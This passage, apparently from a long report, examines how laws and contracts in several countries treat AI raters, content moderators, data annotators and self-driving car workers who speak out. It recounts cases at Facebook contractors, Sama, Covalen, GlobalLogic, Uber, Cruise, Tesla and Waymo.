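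She has a good argument for making any reform retrospective, because the people who have watched the past few years of AI development have already signed their contracts. A ban on all NDAs would go too far, because it would also free people to publish methods of attack and users' conversations. British law already voids NDAs that block protected disclosures, so AI insiders would probably benefit more from narrower changes. Parliament could extend the protection to self-employed testers and let workers go public if their warnings go unanswered for a fixed period.

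It would also help if contracts contained fewer void clauses. The employment barrister Georgina Calvert-Lee still sees "over-reaching NDAs" in settlement agreements, according to So (2026), in *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can discipline the lawyers who draft such agreements, has said it will act against those who misuse NDAs. That could discourage clauses that no court would enforce but still frighten the people who sign them.

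### Kenya and the Philippines

As of 2025, neither Kenya nor the Philippines had a general whistleblower law for private companies, though politicians in both countries had repeatedly proposed one. Overseers there depend mostly on labour law.

A remote operator in the Philippines who is a regular employee can lose the job only for a cause the law recognises, and only after notice and a chance to respond. If the employer breaks these rules, a labour tribunal can order it to rehire the operator with back pay. But wilful breach of trust is a recognised cause, and an employer could argue that the operator committed one by describing a stranded car to a journalist. Complaining to the labour authorities about unpaid wages is much safer, because the law specifically forbids employers from punishing it.

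These rules don't help independent contractors. Silva cites a 2025 report that Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI earned less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or paid leave. Scale AI replied that workers on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. Such a worker would first have to prove they were really an employee.

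Kenyan law gives raters more grounds for a legal claim. Kenya's constitution protects freedom of expression and fair labour practices, and its bill of rights, unlike the First Amendment, binds private parties as well as the state. The Access to Information Act of 2016 also forbids penalising people at work for disclosing confidential information in the public interest. The Act treats a report to a suitable public body as being in the public interest, but someone who went to a newspaper would probably have to prove that the disclosure met that test. An employee can also sue for unfair dismissal, though compensation is normally limited to twelve months' pay.

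The developer may be harder to hold liable than the local employer. When data workers sued Google and Meta, both companies denied being responsible as employers and pointed to their suppliers, Silva writes. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal nevertheless allowed content moderators hired by an outsourcing firm to sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had wronged the moderators. A Kenyan bill proposed the same year would have made the outsourcing firm alone liable for such claims.

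The law of the developer's country seldom protects raters who work abroad. American courts have generally refused to apply federal bans on retaliation to people employed outside the United States. In 2006, for example, an appeals court rejected a Sarbanes-Oxley claim by an Argentine who had worked for Latin American subsidiaries of the medical device maker Boston Scientific. Foreigners can still receive whistleblower awards from the SEC, as Cleary Gottlieb notes. A rater in Nairobi could therefore receive an award for reporting fraud on American investors but have no American remedy if the employer fired them for it.

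British tribunals usually require a strong connection between the job and Britain, though the danger may be abroad. The EU directive does not expressly exclude suppliers' staff outside Europe, but an Irish court would struggle to make a Kenyan firm rehire someone. For these workers, the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool may offer better protection than any right to sue.

### One disclosure in three cities

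Suppose an American company's chatbot, already on sale worldwide, tells people with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine immediately, which can cause dangerous seizures. A rater employed by an outsourcing firm reports this to a manager through the firm's official procedure. Four months later, the public version still gives that advice. The rater tells a newspaper what the chatbot recommends and when the firm learned of it, but hands over no user data or internal documents. The firm fires the rater for breaking an NDA.

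In Dublin, the rater has a reasonable case with one weakness. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, which puts the directive into effect, also covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, so the rater doesn't need to find a breach of EU law. But the rater never told an authority, and under the directive's test the firm's silence alone does not justify going public. The rater would have to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest. That is plausible because a user could follow the advice at any time, though the firm might ask why the rater then waited four months.

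The firm could also cite an Irish exception for problems that the worker or employer is responsible for detecting. The exception does not apply if the employer did something wrong, and ignoring the warning arguably counts. If the rater had also reported to an authority at the start, the authority's ordinary three-month deadline would have passed, and the rater's case would be much easier.

The rater's position is probably strongest in London. The law there covers disclosures about dangers to health, and because the rater had already warned the manager, it can also protect a disclosure to the press. The rater also followed the official procedure and took no money. The firm would stress that it had promised the developer secrecy. A tribunal would weigh that promise against a serious danger that had continued for four months, and would probably find the disclosure reasonable. If it did, the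 NDA could not justify the dismissal.

In Nairobi, the rater could argue that the dismissal was unfair and that the Access to Information Act protected the disclosure, but could not point to a clear legal test for when going to the press is protected. Suing the developer as well might be possible after the ruling on Meta, but it would be slow. The first moderator's case began in 2022, and the courts took more than two years just to settle whether Kenya could hear it. The rater would have been safer reporting anonymously to the AI Office. A rater in London who had seen the same answers could have gone to the newspaper at much less risk.

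## What happened when raters and moderators spoke out

Several groups of moderators and raters have gone to the press since 2019, many of them in breach of an NDA. To judge the results, it helps to know what the workers revealed, whether the public could have learned it another way, what changed, and how speaking out hurt them and their colleagues.

### Facebook's moderators in Phoenix and Tampa

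In early 2019 the journalist Casey Newton published interviews with a dozen current and former moderators of Facebook posts who worked for the outsourcing firm Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona. All had signed NDAs. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) explained that they could not even acknowledge that Facebook was Cognizant's client. The agreements were meant to stop angry users from tracking down moderators, and to stop moderators from leaking users' personal information. Both are good reasons for some secrecy, but they don't apply to most of what the moderators revealed. The moderators earned about $28,800 a year and had nine minutes a day to recover from disturbing material, and some still had symptoms of trauma after leaving.

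That May, Facebook promised some of its moderators a little more pay and support, Gizmodo Australia reported. In June, Newton published a second investigation, into Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. Three former moderators, Shawn Speagle, Michelle Bennetti and Melynda Johnson, broke their NDAs under their own names, which Packt Hub (2019) describes as a first for Facebook moderators. The NDAs were 14 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Report reveals desperate working conditions of Facebook moderators*, and Cognizant's two-year contract with Facebook was worth $200 million. Newton also found that the Tampa site had never consistently met Facebook's 98% accuracy target. Cognizant told Business Insider India that it worked hard to keep the site safe, clean and supportive.

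An NDA also limited what the public could learn from a lawsuit against Facebook. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts for a different contractor, sued the company in September 2018 over post-traumatic stress, but her complaint left out details of what she had seen because of the NDA she had signed. Facebook settled in May 2020 for $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators in four states, including Arizona and Florida. Each would get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could get much more. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling and to mute videos by default. Scola sued before Newton's first article, so the moderators who spoke to him were not the only cause of the settlement, but the publicity probably made Facebook more willing to settle.

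Neither company appears to have sued the three who gave their names. But that October, Cognizant announced it would leave content moderation, which it said was "not in line with our strategic vision", according to The Verge's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*. The decision affected about 6,000 jobs worldwide, most of them held by people who had never spoken to a reporter. Cognizant was cutting thousands of other jobs at the time, so it may have wanted to leave anyway. Facebook continued to use other contractors, whose moderators kept the raise.

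### Daniel Motaung and the moderators in Nairobi

Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing firm. Sama dismissed him in 2019 after he tried to organise his colleagues. It accused him of coercing them and of putting its relationship with Facebook at risk. In February 2022 Time published his account and evidence that some moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Facebook had announced the Nairobi centre years earlier, but outsiders had no easy way to learn what the work paid or how it affected the moderators.

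Sama responded two days later with a statement, *What TIME got wrong*, which is listed in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's file on the case. But within weeks, Time reported that Sama was raising the moderators' pay by 30 to 50 percent. This is one of the clearest examples of a disclosure helping the speaker's colleagues, although the raise came too late for Motaung.

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging exploitation and union-busting. Meta's lawyers then asked the Kenyan judge to stop him and his legal team from discussing the case publicly. A worker who has broken an NDA may therefore also face an attempt to silence them through the court.

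In early 2023 Sama stopped doing content moderation, which it later said it regretted taking on, and Meta moved the work to another contractor. Former Sama moderators, eventually 185 of them, went to court over losing their jobs and alleged that the new contractor had refused to hire them. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that 81% of the 144 moderators who were clinically assessed had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Those moderators were suing, so the rate among all of Sama's moderators may have been lower.

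A 2024 ruling let the moderators sue Meta in Kenya, but there appears to have been no final judgment by early December 2026. In a separate case, 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or a little under $1 million, though a court may award a different amount.

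### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

Sama turned to labelling data, which is usually less upsetting than moderation. One job was to label images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* recounts that on 27 February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published what the annotators had told them. The clips showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and some showed bank cards. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said in an interview quoted by The Decoder.

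According to Kanchwala (2026), Meta replied that humans may review users' interactions with the glasses, but it did not directly address the intimate footage. A careful buyer could therefore have known that somebody might watch. It is less clear how much choice buyers had. The Next Web says users opt into sharing footage for AI training, while The Decoder reports that users could not turn the processing off. But no buyer could have known that intimate clips with visible faces were reaching people in Nairobi, which only the annotators and the two companies knew.

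They also disclosed it responsibly, describing the scenes without identifying anyone. Complete silence would have protected the people in the clips less, because they could not have objected to something they didn't know about.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta in early March, and Kenya's confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya (2026). American customers sued Meta for advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*). A few interviews led to action in three countries, though an investigation and a lawsuit don't establish that Meta broke the law.

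Speaking out soon led to job losses among the annotators and their colleagues. Meta paused its work with Sama in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026), and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. The cut went far beyond the people who had talked, although the headline of WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) suggests that the company singled them out. Most of those who lost their jobs had probably never spoken to a Swedish journalist.

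Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards", but did not say which ones. Sama said it was surprised and had not heard of any failure beforehand. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama had tried to keep the work. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of enforcing "standards of secrecy" and retaliating against the workers. Meta did not respond to that allegation.

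The redundancy notices came less than seven weeks after the articles, which supports Wambalo's account. Meta could argue that customers expect it to drop a supplier whose staff talk about customers' private lives, though it has not publicly given this reason. The argument would be fair if someone had leaked clips or names, but it is a poor reason to punish people who revealed only that they were receiving the footage.

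In April, Sama still planned to keep labelling data for other clients, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. By November it was closing. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) described a letter in which Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits, but losing the client that supported much of its Nairobi workforce probably contributed. Sama may have little money left to pay the former moderators who are still suing, in which case their compensation would depend largely on whether the courts hold Meta liable.

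### Covalen

Meta's contractors have also lost work even when nobody had disclosed anything. Covalen, an Irish firm with about 2,000 employees in Dublin, moderates content and helps train AI for Meta. Some of its staff write prompts meant to get past the safety guardrails of Meta's AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), which is red-teaming work.

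In November 2025 Covalen began consulting staff about redundancies, and about 300 people eventually lost their jobs. Members of the Communications Workers' Union went on strike in January 2026. The union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026) lists their demands as union recognition, better working conditions and collective bargaining. They also wanted better redundancy terms. Covalen was offering the legal minimum of two weeks' pay for each year of service, plus a single extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone with five years at the company would get at most €6,600, and many with less than two years would get nothing.

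The strike did not save their jobs. In March Meta said it would use advanced AI to rely less on outside moderators, and in April Covalen told staff that about 720 more jobs were at risk, as RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins* reported. Workers struck again in May and protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters on the 29th, with the dispute still unresolved. Covalen said it was engaging "directly and proactively" with the affected teams and following the required consultation process.

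Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, attributes the 720 job losses to Meta's decision to use fewer suppliers, so they may not have been punishment for the strike. Meta had announced that decision publicly, and it affected more than one firm. For the same reason, Meta might have cut some of Sama's work in 2026 even if the annotators had kept quiet. But the plan to use fewer suppliers doesn't explain why Meta acted so suddenly, or why it blamed Sama's standards.

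The strikers got plenty of publicity for their redundancy terms. They seem to have said little about what happened when they attacked Meta's models, which would have been harder for the public to find out.

### Google's raters and the pay survey

On 21 January 2025, Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who led a team of raters at GlobalLogic, and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union sent their roughly 1,800 colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. They used the company's internal social channels (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). Two weeks later, GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on these "social spaces".

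Fraizer describes a ban on using the channels during working hours. The union alleges that the policy banned talk about wages but allowed other subjects unrelated to work, according to a summary of its complaint in Eidelson (2025), *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. The difference matters because, under American labour law, an employer can sometimes ban all chat during working hours, but one that allows talk about films and pets must generally allow talk about pay too. In a recording of a staff meeting, which supports the union's account, a manager encourages raters to share memes and jokes but says that money, days off and benefits are for one-on-one conversations.

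The day after that meeting, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with the parent company, Hitachi. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 am the following Monday, and by 1 pm GlobalLogic had fired Levario. He told Eidelson that the stated reason was a breach of the new policy. GlobalLogic then dismissed two more workers. One, Michael Bailey, had recorded his own disciplinary meeting, with consent, and shared the recording in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and found it. The other had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could make them ineligible for the union.

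The survey reported in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* found that super raters in the same role earned between $20 and $30 an hour, and that 70% of those promoted got no raise. More than 80% of respondents had no paid time off. The letter doesn't give the number of replies, and unhappy workers were probably the most likely to answer. The survey was still useful, because outsiders could hardly have compiled these figures, and many raters couldn't have known before it that a colleague earned 50% more for the same job.

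Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, but GlobalLogic does not seem to have met the letter's demands. By September more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI had lost their jobs, and HR Grapevine (2025) reported the workers' claims that the company was retaliating. That is possible, but GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of people early in the year, so the workforce was shrinking anyway. The three individual dismissals are much better evidence of retaliation than the mass layoffs, because each closely followed specific things that person had said.

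The union took the dismissals to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The docket for its first complaint, the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), lists allegations of retaliation and coercive rules. That case was still open in December 2025, and a second, over a discharge, was open in April 2026. No ruling in either has been found. For much of 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases. It has since regained a quorum, with a Republican majority that may reconsider several labour precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. Even with a good case, Levario may have waited well over a year for a decision.

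GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against its code of conduct. The raters were working on Google's products, but neither docket names Google as an employer, so Google won't have to do anything even if the union wins everything it asked for.

### What raters said about rushed judgements

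Unlike the pay survey, other disclosures by raters helped the public judge whether Google's AI was safe, and these began earlier. In 2023 six contract workers told Bloomberg how they assessed answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, on subjects in which they had no particular expertise, such as medication doses and state laws. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes, according to the article, which OSNews quotes. Only an insider could reveal how little time and expertise the raters had, though anyone could catch the chatbot recommending a wrong dose.

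The complaints were much the same two years later. In the 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of the data workers had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Nearly half got tasks at least once a week for which they felt inadequately trained. One worker for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video, which might last three hours, broke any rules. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having two hours to make an AI system misbehave and getting no pay if they failed. Paying testers that way encourages them to look for the easiest failure to trigger.

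Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them, but in late 2024 it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. This could be sensible if Google gives such ratings less weight, since a layperson can tell whether a medical answer is clear, but it would be dangerous if a high score for clarity were treated as evidence that the answer was correct. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* recounts that the rater who had to work on chemotherapy for bladder cancer kept picturing someone who had just received the diagnosis, sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing.

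The people who made these disclosures seem to have faced milder consequences than those who campaigned over pay, perhaps because many of them were anonymous. Rachael Sawyer, however, criticised the work under her own name, and had earlier refused to sign a waiver acknowledging that it could harm her mental health, apparently without consequences. But the disclosures also seem to have changed little. There is no sign that Google lengthened the time limits or brought back the old rule about expertise.

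Pay and safety are hard to separate completely. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic stopped its moderators from asking one another too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy. If that is right, a firm trying to discourage union talk also made it harder for moderators to check difficult judgements with colleagues.

### When the developer ends the contract

The laws against retaliation mostly deal with employers that punish their employees. They fit Levario's dismissal well, but not what happened at Sama. Meta stopped buying a service from Sama rather than dismissing anyone there, and Sama then had no work for 1,108 people, which is a genuine reason for redundancy. An annotator who sued Sama would have to explain what Sama did wrong, and one who sued Meta would first have to overcome the argument that Meta never employed them.

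This gives a contractor's staff a reason to keep quiet that isn't in any NDA. Someone willing to lose their own job over a disclosure may not be willing to risk a thousand other people's. The supplier has the same worry, and may silence its staff more strictly than the developer asked. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that Google's use of contractors "is a union-busting tool in and of itself". That may overstate Google's intent, since companies also outsource to save money and hire quickly, but the effect on someone deciding whether to speak could be the same.

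A developer must still be able to leave a bad supplier. If moderators reveal that a contractor mistreats them, many readers will want the client to end the contract, and it would be odd to condemn the client for doing so. The fairest way to judge a termination is by what the developer did before and after it. A termination is less suspicious if the developer had complained about the supplier before the disclosure or was cutting other suppliers at the same time, and more suspicious if the developer sends identical work to a new firm under the same conditions. Meta was reducing its use of other suppliers in 2026, which counts in its favour, but Sama's claim that it had received no complaint counts against Meta. Meta could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the standards it says Sama failed to meet.

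### The cases that never became news

All of these cases reached the press, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. A rater who warns a manager and gets the problem fixed has no reason to call a reporter, and no one writes about a rater who complains once and then stops receiving tasks. The known cases probably overstate how often speaking out leads to a public fight, and they can't show how often a private warning works.

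These public accounts are also mostly about working conditions. The annotators in Nairobi are a partial exception, because they revealed what a product did to its users, as Tesla's image labellers had three years earlier. Raters know how models behave, but they have several reasons to talk about pay first. It affects them directly, and they can prove it with a payslip, while a chatbot's bad answer may disappear in the next version. American law also protects them much better when they discuss wages with colleagues than when they criticise the product. Reporters may add to the imbalance, since a story about an exhausted worker is easier to tell than one about a flawed rating guideline.

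The lack of warnings from raters and moderators about dangerous models is weak evidence that they have seen nothing dangerous, because many may have talked only about what was safest to discuss.

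## What happened when people in the car industry spoke out

Disclosures by car industry workers have mostly been about danger rather than pay. A faulty car can kill someone who never agreed to use it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can also order a recall, so a person who sees a car fail has an obvious regulator to tell. Even so, the remote operators who help driverless cars have told the public very little.

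### What seven companies would not tell a senator

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote operators to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In the letters, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, he asked how often the cars need help, where the operators work and whether they can drive the cars. He also asked for details of every crash or near miss involving an operator.

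The first answer came the next day at a Senate hearing. Axios reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed under questioning by Markey that some of the company's operators work in the Philippines. The operators had known this all along. On 16 February the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the transportation secretary to investigate. Carter is a Republican, so the concern extended beyond Markey's party.

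The companies gave more detail in their written replies. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora employs all its operators directly, in Texas and Pennsylvania. Waymo named four sites: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines, where vendors help supervise the staff. Only its American staff deal with collisions and the police. Tesla's operators may drive a car themselves only as a last resort, and can take over only when it is stationary or barely moving. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% now.

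None of the seven companies would say how often operators intervene. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies", and Tesla left the question out of its reply. May Mobility argued that companies count interventions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the number of requests "not material" because the car resolves most of them itself before an operator answers. It added that the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Aurora offered a private briefing instead, and Waymo and Tesla said they were open to further discussion. A confidential briefing might satisfy a regulator, but passengers would still not have the figures when deciding whether to ride.

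The public has one such figure because insiders disclosed it. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 support workers for every car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles. The second figure came from two people familiar with Cruise's operations, according to a passage quoted in DSHR's Blog (2023). Within days Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed the report in a comment on Hacker News, as Gizmodo noted. But he said the figure measured how often cars opened a session with an operator, and that the car often solved the problem before anyone looked, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

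Vogt's explanation supports Waymo's objection, since a count of requests exaggerates how much the cars depend on people. Waymo could fix that by publishing how many requests there were, how many an operator answered and how many of those answers changed the car's plan.

Waymo's published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often operators answer requests from its cars. Seventy operators on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drive about four million miles in that time. If every operator were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer one request about every three miles, which is close to Cruise's figure. The true rate is probably much lower because operators spend time waiting, but an outsider cannot tell how much lower.

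Markey's letter shows how a disclosure can be misread when nobody can question its source. The letter cited a former Waymo "remote operator" who reported intervening about 30 times a day in 2021. Markey contrasted this with the 21 disengagements from automated driving that Waymo reported for its test cars in 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. But the original Reuters article, reprinted in Insurance Journal's *It Turns Out That Humans Are Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups* (2021), describes a safety operator, who sits in a test car ready to take over. The two figures also cover different years, and California does not require companies to report every time a test driver takes the wheel. The man had spoken anonymously because of confidentiality concerns. If he had been free to give his name, Markey's staff could have asked him what he had counted.

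On 31 March, Markey published his findings, asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill with "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In a June letter, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal were still complaining that self-driving companies have to give NHTSA little safety data (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Could operators have told the public?

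Markey did not ask what operators may say about their work, but some of the companies' replies describe rules that bear on it. Zoox told him that its operators have confidentiality obligations and may not take sensitive information out of the operations centre or store it on their own devices. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and records operators' screens, and Aurora links each recorded session to the operator's user ID.

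These rules protect passengers' privacy and keep operators from being distracted. They also mean that an operator who spoke to a reporter would have no copy of anything to support the story, while the company could often work out who had handled the incident. Only Aurora promised in its reply not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, and that promise was about an internal reporting programme.

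There are few public accounts of the remote operator's job. Efrati's *Troubled Waymo Worker Shows Human Problems Continue* described teams in control rooms watching Waymo's test cars. Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (August 2026) is an interview with a pseudonymous contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots, who can describe the condition of the cars but not the requests they send to operators. No remote operator's contract appears to be public, so outsiders can't know exactly what these workers have agreed to.

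An operator could probably describe a shift without harming anyone, for example by saying that they handled 40 requests for help and that the car's proposed action was unsafe in three of them. A manager or an analyst is more likely to know the rate of requests across the whole fleet, which Waymo tracks by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Even if every operator were free to speak, the public would probably still need a rule requiring companies to publish that rate.

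Individual incidents are different, because an operator may be one of the few people who know what happened. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an operator, according to Markey's office. An operator who disclosed such an incident might have to admit a mistake. Waymo immediately decertifies operators who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. This may be good safety practice, but it also gives operators a reason to keep quiet.

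The incident also bears on whether operators are drivers. Waymo told the Senate that its operators give guidance and do not drive remotely. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo is denying only full remote control. He writes that an operator who tells a car what colour a traffic light is does part of the driving. That seems right for such cases, though checking whether a passenger has left a mess on the seat is not driving. Companies can more easily keep the distinction vague when the people who do the work stay silent.

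### The warning inside Uber

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test operations, emailed a warning to the head of the self-driving unit, the vice-president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. They could have acted on it at once. Fortune (2018) gave the email's length as 890 words, and Gizmodo Australia reported that Miller sent it just before leaving for another job.

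SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller as writing that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". Backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also complained that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk. He blamed both the technology and the backup drivers, some of whom seemed poorly trained. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) explains that Uber had recently begun letting backup drivers work alone, and that Miller wanted a second person back in each car.

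Five days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators concluded that the only backup driver had been distracted by a phone. Miller's remedy, a second person, addressed this danger because that person might have noticed the distraction or seen Herzberg, though nobody can prove that it would have saved her. Uber could hardly have found and trained enough people in five days, but it could have stopped the tests in an afternoon. Nothing public shows that any recipient tried to stop them.

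Uber suspended its road tests after the death. Eight months later, it prepared to resume them with two people in each car, as Miller had asked. Uber announced that plan in November 2018, before The Information published the email on 10 December, so the publicity cannot have caused the change. The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* shows that the email surfaced just as Uber was about to resume testing. Uber told The Information that its whole team was focused on returning "safely and responsibly", according to MyJoyOnline.

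Publication of Miller's concerns showed that executives had received a specific warning. The next year, federal investigators named Uber's inadequate safety culture among the underlying causes of the crash, although they put the main blame on the backup driver. A reporter might not have managed to publish the concerns in the five days before the crash. A call to Arizona's transport officials would have been faster, but the state had few rules for them to enforce.

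### The letter to Cruise's regulator

In May 2022, an anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which was deciding whether Cruise could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The employee described cars that regularly lost contact with the company and stopped in the road, sometimes blocking traffic, and said that staff generally did not think Cruise was ready to launch but were afraid to admit it.

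The commission approved the paid service on 2 June. It is unclear whether the commissioners had read the letter. Wired reported in July that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stalled later in June after losing contact with a company server, which made the employee's account much more believable. After the letter made the news, the commission told reporters it was looking into the allegations. It does not appear to have published any findings, and in August 2023 it let Cruise expand its service. In response to the allegations, Cruise said that several government agencies track its safety record and that it was proud of that record.

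On 2 October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. State regulators withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars that month because of the crash and how Cruise had described it to them. The employee's letter had warned mostly about stalled cars, so a prompt inquiry into it might not have prevented this injury, though it might have revealed earlier whether Cruise was hiding safety problems.

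The employee's anonymity may have contributed to the weak response. A regulator cannot easily ask an unknown writer for the dates of the incidents, or judge what the writer was in a position to see. A reporting system that lets officials send questions to an anonymous person would solve much of this problem.

### Tesla's images and files

In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with nine former Tesla employees, that groups of employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One recording showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a car hitting a child. Some of the nine had labelled images to train Tesla's driving software. Tesla told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used at work could show where a recording had been made.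 Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

A later account supports part of this. A worker who joined Tesla's New York factory in 2022 told Business Insider that colleagues had passed round footage of a car hitting a boy on a bicycle, according to Driving.co.uk's *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of 'dystopian company'*. It may have been the same recording.

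A Tesla owner sued the day after the Reuters article, and Markey and Blumenthal wrote to the company asking for an explanation. No regulator appears to have penalised Tesla over the images. The disclosure was still valuable because customers had no other way of finding out. The former employees could describe the practice without identifying anyone in the recordings.

Lukasz Krupski's disclosure is harder to judge. Krupski, then a service technician for Tesla in Norway, says he raised safety concerns inside the company and then found he could open internal files far beyond what his job required. Tesla dismissed him in 2022. He gave about 100 gigabytes of data to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which began publishing the "Tesla Files" in May 2023. The files included more than 2,400 customer complaints about cars accelerating by themselves, more than 1,500 about braking, and personal data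 on more than 100,000 current and former employees.

The complaints were important evidence but did not prove that the cars were defective. NHTSA had examined earlier reports of Teslas accelerating unexpectedly and concluded in 2021 that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Krupski should have protected the employees' data better. He wanted to show that Tesla stored such data carelessly, but a few records with the names removed could have shown that. Handelsblatt told Tesla that it did not intend to publish the personal information.

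Tesla blamed a "disgruntled former employee" and won court orders to seize electronic devices and prevent further use of the data. The Dutch data protection authority said within days that it was looking into the matter. Krupski later said NHTSA had interviewed him several times.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the system that checks whether drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, are paying attention. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, almost two years before Handelsblatt published its reporting on Krupski's information. His information may have helped, but no public evidence shows that it caused the recall.

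### The vehicle safety whistleblower programme

Under a law that Congress passed in 2015, an employee or contractor of a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership can be paid for reporting a serious safety problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The payment is 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that the agency collects as a result, if those penalties exceed $1 million. The person must provide original information about a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to report, and the problem must be likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. If the company has an internal channel that protects people from retaliation, they normally have to report the problem there too, unless they reasonably expect retaliation or believe that the company already knows.

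The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In August 2016 Kim flew to Washington and told NHTSA that Hyundai had recalled too few cars with an engine defect that could make them stall or catch fire. Hyundai fired him that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. The company took him back after a South Korean government agency ordered it to, but he soon left.

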